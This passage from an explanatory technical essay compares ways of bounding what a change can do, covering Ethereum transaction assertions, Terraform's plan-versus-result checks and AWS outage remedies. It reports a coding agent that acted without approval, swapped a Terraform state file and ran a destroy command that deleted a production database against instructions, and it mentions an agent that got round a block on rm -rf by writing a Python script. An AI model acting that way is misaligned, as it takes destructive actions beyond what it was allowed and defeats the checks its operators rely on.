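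A participant in *EIP-7906* raised this problem and proposed exempting repayments from the rollback. Forshtat preferred to move the repayment into the validation stage, where a failed assertion can't undo it. The participant replied that the public queue of pending transactions rejects changes of that kind during validation, so sponsored transactions would have to use private queues. The sponsor also couldn't screen out hostile users by simulation, because it would be open to simulation spoofing. The assertion might depend on a value that the user changes from another account after the sponsor has agreed to pay.

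### Whether Ethereum will adopt it

As of early December 2026, nobody can use these assertions on the main Ethereum network. *EIP-8081* (Beiko, Stokes and colleagues, 2025) lists the proposed changes for Hegotá, an upgrade planned for 2027. In mid-November 2026, EIP-7906 was one of 20 proposals with the status "considered for inclusion", which means developers are evaluating them but have not committed to them, according to the Ethereum website's page on *Hegotá*. The frame transactions that EIP-7906 needs have the firmer status "scheduled".

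The team behind Geth, one of the main programs for running Ethereum, ranks the proposal in its top tier in *Hegotá is for Hardness* and considers it one of the most critical security improvements available. The Ethereum Foundation's *EF Protocol* (2026) includes it in a package of extensions to frame transactions, as a protection against contracts that drain wallets. In *EIP-8081*, however, Toni, writing for the Foundation's Protocol Architecture team, made support depend on whether the proposal is ready.

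Whether EIP-7906 is included in the Hegotá upgrade may well depend on how ready it is. The first test network for frame transactions, *frames-devnet-0*, was due to activate them on 24 September 2026 and did not include EIP-7906. One developer has since reported a working demonstration of assertions on a test network. According to Basis Desk's *Ethereum Core Devs Drop FOCIL from Hegotá Fork* (2026), developers agreed on 3 December to remove one of the upgrade's two main features, partly because it was too complex, and planned to decide within two weeks what else the upgrade would contain.

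### The Bybit theft as a test

On 21 February 2025, attackers stole about $1.5 billion in ETH and related tokens from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. Bybit kept the funds in a Safe, a wallet contract that acts only with signatures from several owners. The attackers had tampered with the Safe website that Bybit's staff used to prepare transactions. The site showed three signers a routine transfer of ETH to another Bybit wallet, but the transaction they signed was a different one.

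That transaction moved no money. It made the wallet execute a `delegatecall`, an instruction that runs another contract's code as if it were the wallet's own, with full access to the wallet's storage. The attackers' code had a function innocuously named `transfer`, which wrote a new address into the wallet's storage slot 0. In a Safe wallet, slot 0 holds the address of the contract that contains the wallet's actual program. From then on, the wallet ran the attackers' program, and they emptied it in later transactions that needed no signature from Bybit.

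An assertion would therefore have had to stop a change of control, since the transfers came afterwards. Some plausible assertions would have worked and others would not:

| Assertion on the signed transaction | Actual outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The wallet sends no assets to strangers | It sent nothing | Pass |
| No `Transfer` event names the wallet as sender | No such event | Pass |
| The other Bybit wallet receives the agreed ETH | It received nothing | Fail |
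| Slot 0 of the wallet does not change | It changed to the attackers' contract | Fail |
| In the wallet's storage, only the transaction counter may change | The counter and slot 0 changed | Fail |

The signers probably wouldn't have thought to forbid a change to slot 0. They believed they were approving a transfer, and few people who move money for an exchange know how their wallet's storage is arranged. A developer who works with Safe wallets makes the general point in *EIP-7906* that "the attacks tend to be the ones nobody thought to put on the list". The last rule in the table doesn't require anyone to anticipate the attack. An ordinary ETH transfer from a Safe changes only the counter in the wallet's storage, so a developer could write the rule by looking at one.

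But the rule would have been useless if the website had supplied it with each transaction, because the attackers controlled the website and could have removed the assertion or replaced it with one that always passed. Forshtat and colleagues address this by having the account itself refuse any transaction that lacks a particular assertion. They add that the contract containing the assertion must not be upgradeable, since the transaction could otherwise replace the assertion before the check. Bybit would have needed to set this up in advance, with a separate procedure for genuine upgrades, which do change slot 0. It would also have needed a new kind of wallet, because anyone with enough owners' signatures can submit an existing Safe's transaction in the ordinary format, which has no assertion frames.

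Safe wallets can already use "guards", which are contracts that run checks before or after a transaction. A guard that checks afterwards usually has to read the wallet's state by calling the wallet itself. As Forshtat notes in the thread, an attacker who has replaced the wallet's program also controls what those calls return, whereas `TXTRACE` reads the changed slots directly. A guard that checks beforehand avoids this problem. After the Bybit theft, one participant wrote a guard that permits `delegatecall` only to contracts on an approved list, which would have blocked the attackers' transaction without any change to Ethereum. The theft therefore illustrates what assertions could catch, but it doesn't show that Ethereum needs them. The argument for EIP-7906 depends more on attacks for which nobody has yet written a guard.

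### Ways to defeat an assertion

Forshtat and colleagues consider the main danger to be an assertion that checks too little and gives users false confidence, so they want wallets to treat an incomplete assertion as no better than none. That is a sensible rule for what a wallet should tell its users, but an incomplete assertion can still prevent losses. Even a very incomplete one that protected only slot 0 would have saved Bybit $1.5 billion.

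A subtler weakness is that a transaction may be able to change the values its assertion checks against. Suppose Alice's assertion requires her to receive at least 99% of the market value of her 10 ETH, rather than a fixed minimum, and reads the price from another contract. At 3,000 USDC per ETH, the minimum is 29,700 USDC. But the assertion runs after the swap, so malicious code in the swap may be able to lower the recorded price to 1,000 first. The minimum would then be 9,900 USDC, and the assertion would pass even if the exchange paid her only 10,000.

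A contract can also return false data only to assertions. `TXTRACE` works only inside an assertion frame, so a contract can detect an assertion by running `TXTRACE` and checking whether it fails. If it succeeds, a malicious token contract can give the assertion a false balance for Alice.

Forshtat and colleagues recommend using reference values that the user fixed when signing, such as 29,554. An assertion may also use the "before" values, which the transaction cannot change, but these are less safe for prices because an attacker can move a price in an earlier transaction in the same block.

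Assertions can also run out of gas. Storage changes are sorted by contract and slot number, so code can find one slot among tens of thousands in a few steps by repeatedly halving the list. Events appear in the order in which contracts emitted them, so checking a rule such as "no `Transfer` event from Alice" requires reading them all. The draft estimates that one transaction can produce about 42,600 events. Reading just one value from each, at 100 gas per read, would use 4.26 million gas. A malicious contract can emit thousands of meaningless events that each use little gas, making the assertion run out of gas before it reaches the relevant one.

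If the assertion frame itself runs out of gas, it fails, and the network undoes the transaction. Alice loses the fee but keeps her tokens. But a wallet may use a general-purpose contract that calls several smaller checks in turn. If that contract ignores a check that ran out of gas, the transaction passes even though some events were never examined. The draft requires such contracts to treat running out of gas as a failure, and recommends rejecting any transaction with more entries than the check has gas to read.

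### What no assertion can reach

Even a perfect assertion applies to only one transaction on one blockchain. Ethereum users routinely give an exchange's contract permission to spend their tokens, often without a limit. If Alice gave such permission last year and the contract turns out to be malicious, its owner can take her tokens in a separate transaction that does not include her assertion. Permissions that she signed but nobody has yet submitted to the network carry the same risk.

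An assertion also cannot check effects that happen later or on another blockchain. Suppose Alice sends USDC to a bridge, a service that accepts tokens on one blockchain and releases the equivalent on another. Her assertion can confirm that the right amount left her account, but it does not run in the separate transaction that releases the tokens on the other chain. A queued withdrawal has the same problem on a single chain.

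Finally, an assertion's "before" values are read when the transaction runs, which may be well after Alice signed it. Suppose she has 5,000 USDC when she signs the swap, and a thief with an old permission takes 2,000 before it runs. The swap then raises her balance from 3,000 by more than 29,554, so her assertion passes. An expiry time would shorten the period in which this could happen. Alice could also require a final balance of at least 34,554 USDC, a figure fixed when she signed. That assertion would fail, and the network would undo the swap, but the thief would still have the 2,000.

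## Terraform: comparing the applied result with the approved plan

Stacks users and Ethereum developers have to write their limits by hand. Terraform, made by HashiCorp, automatically uses the plan it showed the user before a change as the limit, and compares the result with it. This comparison can catch a mistake in carrying out the plan but not a mistake in the plan itself. In February 2026, a mistake in a plan destroyed the production database of an online teaching community.

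### Configuration, state and plan

Terraform is a tool for "infrastructure as code". Its users write text files, called the configuration, that describe the servers, databases and networks they want, and Terraform works out what to create, change or delete. Each item in the configuration is called a resource. Plugins called providers make the changes, with one for Amazon Web Services (AWS), another for Google's cloud, and so on.

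Terraform records the real objects it manages in a state file, which may be on the user's computer or in shared storage. According to HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference*, Terraform creates whatever is in the configuration but not in the state, and destroys whatever is in the state but not in the configuration. An error in the state file can therefore do as much damage as an error in the configuration. If the file is missing, Terraform plans to build everything again, even if it is all already running.

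The command `terraform plan` reads the current settings of the recorded objects and lists the changes that would make them match the configuration. `terraform apply` makes those changes. According to HashiCorp's *Apply Terraform configuration*, Terraform first locks the state file so that no other run can alter it, shows the plan, and waits for the user to type "yes". It then changes the resources, in parallel where they don't depend on each other, and saves the new state. Terraform skips the prompt if the user applies a saved plan or adds an option that approves the plan automatically.

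### The consistency rules on one uploaded file

HashiCorp's tutorial uploads `README.md` to a bucket, a storage container at AWS. In one run the bucket doesn't exist yet, so the plan creates both the bucket and the file. The provider generates the bucket's name only when it creates the bucket, so the plan shows "(known after apply)" instead. Terraform calls this an unknown value.

Terraform asks the provider to plan each resource twice. The first request produces the plan that the user sees. The second comes during the apply, once Terraform has dealt with everything the resource depends on, so by then the bucket has a name. The provider then makes the change and returns the new state of the resource. Let P₁(a), P₂(a) and N(a) be the value of an attribute a in the first plan, the final plan and the new state. HashiCorp's *Terraform Resource Instance Change Lifecycle* sets two rules for known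 values:

- If P₁(a) is known, then P₂(a) = P₁(a).
- If P₂(a) is known, then N(a) = P₂(a).

Together, these rules require every value that the user saw in the plan to appear unchanged in the result. An unknown value may become anything of the right type, such as any text or any number. It may stay unknown in the final plan, but not in the new state. For the uploaded file, a run might look like this:

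| Attribute | First plan | Final plan | New state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `key` (the file's name) | `README.md` | `README.md` | `README.md` | Pass |
| `bucket` | Unknown | `terraform-2023…0001` | `terraform-2023…0001` | Pass |
| `storage_class` | Unknown | Unknown | `STANDARD` | Pass |

If the provider had returned `readme.md` as the file's name, the first row would have failed and Terraform would have reported "provider produced inconsistent result after apply". But if the provider had returned `GLACIER`, a slow archive storage class, the last row would still have passed, because `GLACIER` is text.

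The plan therefore limits the result tightly where its values are known but hardly at all where they are unknown. Open Policy Agent's *Terraform*, a tutorial on checking plans automatically, includes a plan for one small server that leaves 28 attributes unknown, including whether the server gets a public internet address and which firewall rules apply to it. The user could approve this plan, and the result could match it, even though the plan never settled whether strangers can reach the server.

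### What weakens the comparison

The provider both makes the change and reports the result. If it returned the planned values without checking the actual state in AWS, the comparison would pass even if the change had gone wrong. ToolGate's contracts for AI agents have the same weakness, since they test what a tool returns. The provider also determines which differences count. When AWS returns the same value in another format, HashiCorp requires the provider to return it in the form the user wrote. Each report covers only one resource, so if a provider altered a second bucket by mistake, its report on the first would not show it.

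These choices are reasonable for a check meant to find unintentional bugs in plugins. Before version 0.12, Terraform had no such check and saved whatever the provider returned. According to HashiCorp's *Terraform 0.12 Compatibility for Providers*, inconsistent results turned out to be common in existing providers. HashiCorp therefore exempted any provider that used the older development kit.

For an exempt provider, Terraform logs the mismatch as a warning and continues. According to HashiCorp's *Resources*, most installations don't have logging turned on, so few people will see the warning. If another resource uses the altered value, Terraform does report an error, but attributes it to the second resource. Developers can turn on strict errors for each resource type. The exemption is broad. In the forum thread *tolerating it because the provider is using the legacy plugin SDK*, douglasnaphas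 asked about many of these warnings, and another participant explained that the AWS provider still used the older SDK for many resource types. The wrong file name in the example above might therefore have produced only a log warning.

Terraform's knowledge of the starting state is also limited. Before planning, it asks the provider to look for changes made outside Terraform, but HashiCorp describes this as a best effort. Terraform can miss a change if the service never returns the changed value, or if the provider is older than the changed feature. A saved plan can also go out of date. In HashiCorp's tutorial, the user saves a plan to upload the file, deletes the bucket by hand, and then applies the plan. Terraform still attempts the upload, which fails only because AWS reports that the bucket doesn't exist.

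The comparison can also raise false alarms. AWS may report that it has created an object before the object is visible to every part of its system. If the provider looks for the object before then, it finds nothing, and Terraform reports that the resource "was present, but now absent". HashiCorp suggests adding the object to the state file by hand, or deleting it and applying the configuration again. A user who applies the configuration again without first adding or deleting the object could end up with two copies, because the state file has no record of the first.

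Terraform compares the result with the plan only after AWS has made the change, so even a correct error comes too late to prevent it. Each resource's change takes effect separately. When a result is unexpected, Terraform records it in the state file, reports the error and stops. HashiCorp's *Terraform Rollback and Infrastructure Recovery Best Practices* confirms that there is no built-in rollback, so administrators have to restore an earlier configuration or state themselves. That can correct a wrong setting, but if a database was deleted, restoring the configuration would create a new, empty one.

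The comparison is weakest for deletions. According to its source code, Terraform 1.4.7 skips the attribute-by-attribute comparison for deletions, because a deleted object has no attributes left to compare, and requires only that the provider return an empty result. But the important question is whether Terraform deleted the right object, and it has only the plan and the state file to identify that object.

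### Limits that users can add

Terraform users can write further limits into the configuration. The three main ones behave differently when they fail:

| Limit | When Terraform evaluates it | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|
| Postcondition | As soon as the relevant values are known, often after it creates the resource | Error. Terraform does not continue to resources that depend on this one |
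| Check block | As the last step of a plan or apply | Warning only |
| `prevent_destroy` | While making the plan | Error. Terraform rejects the plan |

A postcondition can limit a value that the plan left unknown. HashiCorp gives the example of a new server whose disk must be encrypted. Terraform can read the disk's settings only once the disk exists, so if the check fails, AWS has already created a server with an unencrypted disk. Terraform leaves the server in place but does not process anything that depends on it. HashiCorp's *Custom Conditions* explains that Terraform defers only the conditions that depend on unknown values, so it can evaluate the others during planning and stop before changing anything.

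A postcondition can also block a repair. Suppose it requires a company's website to respond normally, and the site goes down for some unrelated reason. Every later plan then fails, including one that would fix the site. HashiCorp's *Checks* therefore recommends check blocks for the health of a whole system. They can test the same condition, but a failure doesn't stop anything, so they are closer to monitoring than to an effect envelope.

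The setting `prevent_destroy` is a simple frame condition that prevents Terraform from deleting a particular resource or making changes that would require replacing it. HashiCorp recommends it for objects that are hard to reproduce, such as databases, but says to use it sparingly because it blocks some legitimate changes. The setting is part of the resource's own configuration, so if someone removes the whole block from the file, they also remove the protection, and Terraform deletes the real object.

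Teams can also test a plan with separate software before applying it. Open Policy Agent's tutorial sets a blast-radius limit by giving each planned action a score:

| Resource | Create | Modify | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Auto-scaling group, which adds and removes servers automatically | 10 | 1 | 100 |

The software approves a plan automatically if the total is below 30 and the plan doesn't touch permissions. A plan to create one group and one server scores 11 and passes, while a plan to create three groups and one server scores 31 and fails.

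The example is only meant to teach the method, and anyone who copied it would get a limit that misses major changes. Databases have no score, so deleting one adds nothing to the total. The rule on permissions checks for the resource type `aws_iam`, but the AWS provider uses longer names such as `aws_iam_role`, so the rule would never apply. A simple count is harder to get wrong. For example, Terrakube, a platform for running Terraform, has a ready-made rule that pauses for approval when a plan contains more than 5 deletions. Both approaches check a preview, so neither can limit a value that is still unknown at that stage.

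### The DataTalks.Club deletion

The DataTalks.Club community runs free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. On 26 February 2026, its founder, Alexey Grigorev, lost the production system behind the courses, including two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. He describes what happened in detail in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He had been using the coding agent Claude Code to set up a website for a second project.

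The agent recommended giving the second project its own Terraform configuration. Grigorev added it to the existing one instead, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. From then on, a single Terraform command could affect both projects.

Grigorev was working on a new laptop, and the state file was still on his old computer. Without it, Terraform planned to create the whole system again. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalls that the plan listed about a hundred new resources when he expected five or six. The agent was running in a mode that skips permission prompts, and it began applying the plan while he was still thinking about the number. He stopped it, but it had already created some duplicate resources in AWS.

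Grigorev told the agent to identify the duplicates through AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. According to the interview, he also told it not to touch production and to show him the list first. While it worked, he packed up the Terraform folder on his old computer, including the real state file, and copied the archive to the laptop so the agent could compare the new resources with the old ones. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder and, without Grigorev noticing, replaced the state file describing the duplicates with the one describing production.

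When the agent had trouble deleting some of the duplicates one at a time, it proposed running `terraform destroy`, which deletes every resource listed in the state file. It reasoned that Terraform had created the resources, so removing them through Terraform would be cleaner. Grigorev still believed that the state file described the duplicates, so this seemed logical to him and he let the agent proceed. At about 11 p.m. the command deleted the production database, the network, the load balancers and the other servers. Terraform normally warns "There is no undo" and asks for confirmation before deleting anything, but Grigorev's timeline describes the command as auto-approved.

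He expected to restore the database from that morning's automated backup but found that the backups were gone too. AWS's *DeleteDBInstance* says that deleting a database also deletes its automated backups, but not manual snapshots. Terraform deletes the automated backups by default but has an option to keep them. GitLab's *Turn off delete_automated_backups on RDS instances* had proposed changing this default for one of its services, in case Terraform ever deleted a database by accident.

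Around midnight, Grigorev upgraded his AWS support plan, which added about 10% to his bill. Support staff replied within 40 minutes and found a copy of the backup that he could not see. The same AWS page says deleted automated backups "can't be recovered", but AWS says elsewhere that its support team may be able to recover a database for up to six days after deletion. The restoration took about 24 hours and brought back all the homework. One table alone had 1,943,200 rows.

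### Which limits would have stopped it

Terraform did exactly what the plan called for. It took the list of resources from the state file, planned to delete them, and deleted them:

| Limit | Outcome | Would it have stopped the loss of the database? |
|---|---|---|
| The result must match the plan | The plan was to delete every recorded resource, and they are gone | No |
| Postcondition on the database | There is no database left to test | No |
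| Check block | At most a warning after the deletion | No |
| No more than 5 deletions | At least 6 resources deleted | Yes |
| `prevent_destroy` on the database | The plan would delete the database | Yes |
| AWS deletion protection on the database | AWS refuses the request | Yes |
| Delete only resources created that evening | The database was much older | Yes |

The acceptance rule requires the state delta to be contained in a permitted set A. When Terraform compares a result with its plan, the plan supplies A. A destroy plan comes straight from the state file, so when the agent replaced that file, it changed A from the duplicates to the production system. The deletion stayed within the new A, so it passed. Atlassian's script likewise did what its reviewers had approved, with the wrong identifiers. Comparing the result with the plan can show that the system carried out the plan faithfully,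 but somebody still has to judge whether the plan was good.

Reading the plan, a step Grigorev blames himself for delegating, would certainly have helped but might not have been enough. The duplicates came from the same configuration as the originals, so Terraform would have listed both under the same names. The visible differences would have been in details such as AWS's identifiers, and perhaps in the length of the list. Someone who expected to see a database among the duplicates might have approved the plan.

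A strict cap of 5 deletions would have blocked the command, but it might also have blocked the intended cleanup, depending on how many duplicates were left. Terrakube's version would only have paused for approval, and Grigorev already thought the command was sensible. The scoring rule from Open Policy Agent's tutorial might not have paused the command at all, because the resources he lists would score about 10, assuming they included one ordinary server and no auto-scaling group.

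Rules that protect the database are more reliable because they don't depend on how many deletions the user expects. Terraform evaluates `prevent_destroy` before it changes anything, so it would have saved the whole system. AWS's deletion protection would have saved the database, but Terraform might have deleted other resources before AWS rejected the request to delete the database. However, AWS applies its protection to every request, including those from its command-line tool, which the agent was also using. OpenFabr's reference page for the database resource lists deletion protection as optional, and Grigorev had not turned it on.

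The last row of the table comes closest to what Grigorev asked for. He had told the agent to delete only the new resources, but no software enforced that instruction. Enforcing it would require a list of permitted deletions that doesn't come from the state file, such as one based on the creation times that AWS records. The agent had already used AWS to work out which resources were new, so such a list could have existed before the state file changed.

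### The safeguards Grigorev added

Grigorev turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. He acknowledges that someone with access can switch it off from the command line, so it prevents accidents but not deliberate deletion. He also moved the state file to Amazon's online storage, so a new laptop no longer starts with an empty one. In the interview with Rootly, he adds that the new website has its own Terraform project, so destroying one site's infrastructure no longer destroys the other's.

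He also stopped letting the agent run Terraform commands. It now writes a plan, which he reads before running anything himself. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, notes that Claude Code can also ask for permission before certain actions, but some programmers prefer to let it act alone to save time.

Other safeguards are meant to help Grigorev recover if another deletion happens. He now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage, in storage that retains earlier versions of deleted files. Every night at about 3 a.m., an automated process creates a new database from the latest backup and runs a simple query to confirm that it works. It then stops the new database and deletes the previous night's copy. This tests the recovery process, which he had never gone through from start to finish before the incident. Restoring a backup would not recover anything students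 submitted after it was made.

Grigorev doubts that blocking specific commands would be enough. He told Rootly that another coding agent, OpenAI's Codex, reportedly got around a block on the file-deletion command `rm -rf` by writing a Python program that deleted the files. A limit on the effect would cover both methods, but he prefers an agent that cannot reach the production system at all. For a larger team, he would put development and production in separate AWS accounts. As the only person running his own system, he kept a single account and accepted the risk.

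## Amazon Web Services: limits on how much one change may remove

AWS's deletion protection would have saved Grigorev's database, but AWS's own staff and software can also remove too much at once. Two such changes caused major outages in its N. Virginia region. In 2017, a mistyped command removed too many servers. In 2025, an automated clean-up deleted the addresses that customers needed to reach a database service. AWS responded to both partly by limiting how much one change can remove.

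### The 2017 S3 outage

On 28 February 2017, staff of S3, AWS's storage service, were investigating why its billing system was running slowly. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), an authorised employee following an established procedure ran a command at 9:37 a.m. Pacific time to remove a few servers from a subsystem that billing used. The employee entered one input incorrectly, and the command removed more servers than intended.

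Those servers supported two other subsystems. The index subsystem records where every object in the region is, so S3 needs it to read, list, store or delete anything. The placement subsystem allocates space for new objects and depends on the index. Both lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart, which AWS had not done in its larger regions for many years. S3 had grown a great deal in that time, so the restart and its safety checks took longer than expected. Reading, listing and deleting were back to normal at 1:18 p.m., and storing at 1:54 p.m., more than four hours after the command.

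The outage spread to AWS services that rely on S3, including launches of new virtual servers. Slack and Trello were among the products affected, King (2017) reported in *Here's Why Amazon's Cloud Suffered a Meltdown This Week*. For the first two hours, AWS could not update the entries for individual services on its status page because the page's administration tool also depended on S3.

AWS then changed the removal tool to remove capacity more slowly and to block any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum required capacity. AWS did not publish the numbers, but an invented example shows why both limits are useful. Suppose the index subsystem has 1,000 servers and needs at least 800, and a mistyped command asks to remove 300. A rate cap of 10 servers a minute would give staff 20 minutes to notice before the number fell below 800. If nobody noticed, the removal would continue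 unless a capacity floor prevented it. If the floor were set too low, only the rate cap would give staff time to react.

The floor applies to every subsystem, which matters because the employee was trying to remove billing servers and the damage occurred in other subsystems. The floor is still looser than a frame condition that allows only billing servers to change. In the example, the mistyped command could remove 200 index servers without going below the floor, although S3 would keep working.

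Two removals at the same time could also take a subsystem below its floor. Suppose 850 servers remain and two employees each ask to remove 40. Both requests pass because each alone would leave 810, but together they leave 770. To prevent this, the tool has to count removals it has approved but not finished, or handle one request at a time.

### How DynamoDB's addresses disappeared

DynamoDB is a database service. To connect to it, a customer's software looks up a name such as `dynamodb.us-east-1.amazonaws.com` in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns the numerical address of a load balancer. The load balancer passes each request to one of many servers. DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers in each region, and software keeps their DNS records up to date.

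AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes the two parts of this software. The planner monitors the load balancers and regularly produces a new plan, which lists the load balancers for each endpoint (a name that customers connect to) and how much traffic each should receive. Three enactors install the latest plan in Route 53, AWS's DNS service. Each does the same work in a separate availability zone (an isolated group of data centres), so updates continue if one zone fails.

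Before installing a plan, an enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the last one installed. It then updates the endpoints in turn. Each endpoint has a lock so that only one enactor can update it at a time. An enactor that fails to get the lock waits before trying again.

Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, later explained the failure in a conference talk, for which Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025* provides a machine-made transcript. One enactor failed to get a lock several times in a row, which was very unusual, and fell far behind. Meanwhile the planner produced many newer plans. With illustrative plan numbers, the sequence was:

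| Step | Delayed enactor | Second enactor | Plan in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 110 is newer than plan 109 | | 109 |
| 2 | Waits for a lock | Installs plan 145 | 145 |
| 3 | Gets the lock and installs plan 110 | Starts to clean up old plans | 110 |
| 4 | | Deletes plan 110 because it is much older than 145 | 110, now with no addresses |

The enactor's check was correct in step 1 but stale by step 3, and the enactor did not repeat it.

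After step 4, a lookup of DynamoDB's name returned no error and no address. The next installation should have repaired this, but the enactors also kept a "rollback record" pointing to the most recently active plan, so that operators could return to it quickly. That plan no longer existed, and the code could not handle a pointer to a missing plan, so every later installation failed until engineers stepped in.

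### The knock-on failures

The record was empty for about two and a half hours, but the wider disruption lasted more than 14. AWS gives these times:

| Pacific time, 19–20 October 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | DynamoDB's regional endpoint loses all its addresses |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers identify DynamoDB's DNS records as the source |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers restore the records |
| 2:40 a.m. | Customers can connect again, as old DNS answers expire from caches |
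| 5:28 a.m. | EC2, the virtual server service, regains control of all its physical servers |
| 5:30 a.m. | Some network load balancers start to have connection errors |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers turn off automatic failover for those load balancers |
| 1:50 p.m. | EC2 recovers fully |
| 2:20 p.m. | AWS considers the event over |

EC2's management software holds a lease on each physical server, and it needs DynamoDB to renew the leases. Many expired during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the software had so many leases to renew that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system.

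New virtual servers then started faster than EC2 could distribute their network settings. The load balancers' health checks failed on servers that were working but not yet reachable, so the load balancers took healthy capacity out of service. Functions on AWS Lambda and call centres on Amazon Connect also had errors. Restoring the DNS records had reversed the original deletion but had not fixed these other problems.

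### Invariants that would have blocked the deletion

Either of two invariants would have blocked step 4. For every endpoint e, at all times:

- addresses(e) ≠ ∅: a lookup of e returns at least one address.
- active(e) ∉ deleted: nobody has deleted the plan that e is using.

*Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker* (Younas, 2025) tests the second invariant with Spin, a program that explores every order in which a set of processes can run. Spin found a sequence that violated the invariant in a simplified model with one planner and two enactors. The faster enactor installed plan 4 and began to clean up, the slower one installed plan 3, and the clean-up then deleted plan 3.

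The result of a check on these invariants can become stale. If the clean-up had looked up the plan in use before deleting anything, it would have found plan 145, and deleting plan 110 would have seemed safe. The delayed enactor could then have installed plan 110 just before the deletion. To avoid this, the check has to run in the same transaction as the deletion.

Route 53 makes this possible through two rules described in AWS's *ChangeResourceRecordSets*. It carries out either all the changes in a batch or none, and a request to delete a record must give the record's existing values. DynamoDB's lock already used both rules. The lock was a text record naming the enactor that held it, and every batch began by deleting and recreating that record. If another enactor had taken the lock, the values would not match and Route 53 would reject the whole batch. The lock reliably confirmed which enactor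 could write, but not whether that enactor's plan was the newest.

The clean-up could protect the active plan in the same way. Its batch would delete the record that points the endpoint to plan 145, create that record again, and delete plan 110. If the endpoint had switched to plan 110 in the meantime, the first deletion would not match the current record, and Route 53 would leave plan 110 in place. Installing a plan would need a similar check that the plan still exists, in case the clean-up ran first. A batch covers only one hosted zone (a set of records for a domain), so the pointer and the plan would have to be in the same zone.

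It is harder to decide where to enforce the rule that a record is never empty. By Howard's account, the endpoint's own record only pointed to a plan, and the clean-up deleted the plan's records. A check on edits to the endpoint's record would not have caught this. Route 53 would have to follow the pointer before committing a deletion.

Alternatively, the DNS servers could enforce the rule when they answer a lookup. They already do something similar with health checks. As AWS's *How Amazon Route 53 averts failover problems* explains, if every record for a name is unhealthy, Route 53 treats them all as healthy and returns one anyway. That method needs records to choose from, so to keep returning an address after the records are deleted, the servers would have to store the last answer that contained one.

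With either invariant in force, DynamoDB would have run on the outdated plan 110 until the next installation. Howard said the designers had allowed for an old plan becoming active, so this would probably have caused little harm. A third rule, that the plan number may never fall, would have blocked step 3 instead. It would also stop operators from deliberately returning to an earlier plan, unless they reissued it under a new number.

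A more drastic solution is to let nothing else run between the check and the clean-up, which is how Younas fixed the model. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025), which builds on Younas's work, also found no race when an enactor received a plan, installed it and cleaned up in one uninterrupted step. However, the other enactors may have to wait a long time. Both models were made with hindsight and simplify a system that outsiders know only from AWS's public account.

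AWS had no formal model of this system before the outage. According to Kazuya's transcript, the team built one afterwards and found that the original design was correct but the code had come to differ from it in small details. Howard therefore doubted that an earlier model would have helped. This is a good reason to check the invariants in the running system as well as in the design.

### What AWS said it changed

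In its report, AWS does not say that it adopted either invariant. AWS turned off the planner and enactors worldwide and promised to fix the race before turning them on again. It also promised "additional protections" against installing incorrect plans but did not specify them. Howard said the team had fixed the race and validated the fix by 22 October, and had deployed it in every region by 28 October.

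Later that morning, network load balancers removed healthy servers. AWS said in the report that it was adding a "velocity control" to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks cause it to move traffic out of an availability zone. In 2017 one bad command had removed the servers, whereas here software made many small decisions that each looked justified. A cap helps in both cases because it applies whatever the reason for the removal. But AWS's new limit applies to each load balancer separately, so a fault that affects many of them could still remove a lot of capacity in total.

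### Choosing the numbers

AWS's reports give no values for the capacity floors or the velocity control. An operator can set a floor by working back from demand. Suppose a service needs 600 servers at its busiest and must survive the loss of one of three equal zones. Each zone needs 300 servers so that any two can meet peak demand, which makes 900 in total. If the service has 1,000, a tool may remove at most 100, and no zone may fall below 300.

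Someone has to update these figures as demand grows, or the floor will be too low. A system can instead measure capacity at the time of the change. AWS's *Capacity checks for practice runs* describes a service that rehearses the loss of a zone by moving traffic away from it. The service first checks that the other zones have enough capacity, and does not start the rehearsal if they don't.

Setting rate caps takes more judgement. Perot and Schulman (2018), in *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints*, describe a central service at Google that approves or rejects changes to machines. They suggest basing its limits on service-level objectives, which are targets for a service's reliability. In one of their examples, automation may retire at most 1% of one type of load balancer per hour in each data centre. At that rate, a faulty script would need about 100 hours to retire them all.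 In another example, at most 5% of the machines in a data centre's content delivery network may be rebooting at once.

Google had learned this from experience when an engineer tried to send one rack of content delivery machines for disk erasure, but a bug in the query selected every content delivery machine. The clean-up took two days of manual work.

A percentage limit grows with the system but works badly for small groups, since 1% of 20 machines is less than one machine. AWS lets customers of its automation service set the limit as either a percentage or a fixed number. They can also set how many failures will stop the automation from moving on to more machines. Google's service has a similar rule, called automatic braking, under which it stops approving a type of change if recent ones caused trouble. Stopping after failures makes the choice of rate less critical, provided the damage shows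 up quickly.

Even a published reason may not explain the exact number. According to AWS's *How Amazon Route 53 determines whether a health check is healthy*, Route 53 considers a server or other endpoint healthy if more than 18% of its health checkers report that it is healthy. The threshold is meant to prevent a local network fault from making a working endpoint look unhealthy. That explains why the figure is low, but not why AWS chose 18% over 15% or 20%.

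### When a cap blocks an emergency change

A cap slows urgent changes as well as mistakes. Suppose a security flaw requires a reboot of every machine, the cap allows 5% at a time, and each group takes 30 minutes. The repair then takes 10 hours, during which attackers can exploit the flaw. Similarly, if an availability zone really fails, a cap on removals means that some customers' requests will keep going to broken servers.

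Google's service therefore lets staff override a limit, for instance to install an urgent security patch. The override can apply to a particular type of change and expires automatically. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) describes a broader Google programme in which people can bypass automation and software checks only through an audited emergency procedure. It estimates that the programme could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages in its scope. The estimate does not subtract any harm from delayed emergency changes.

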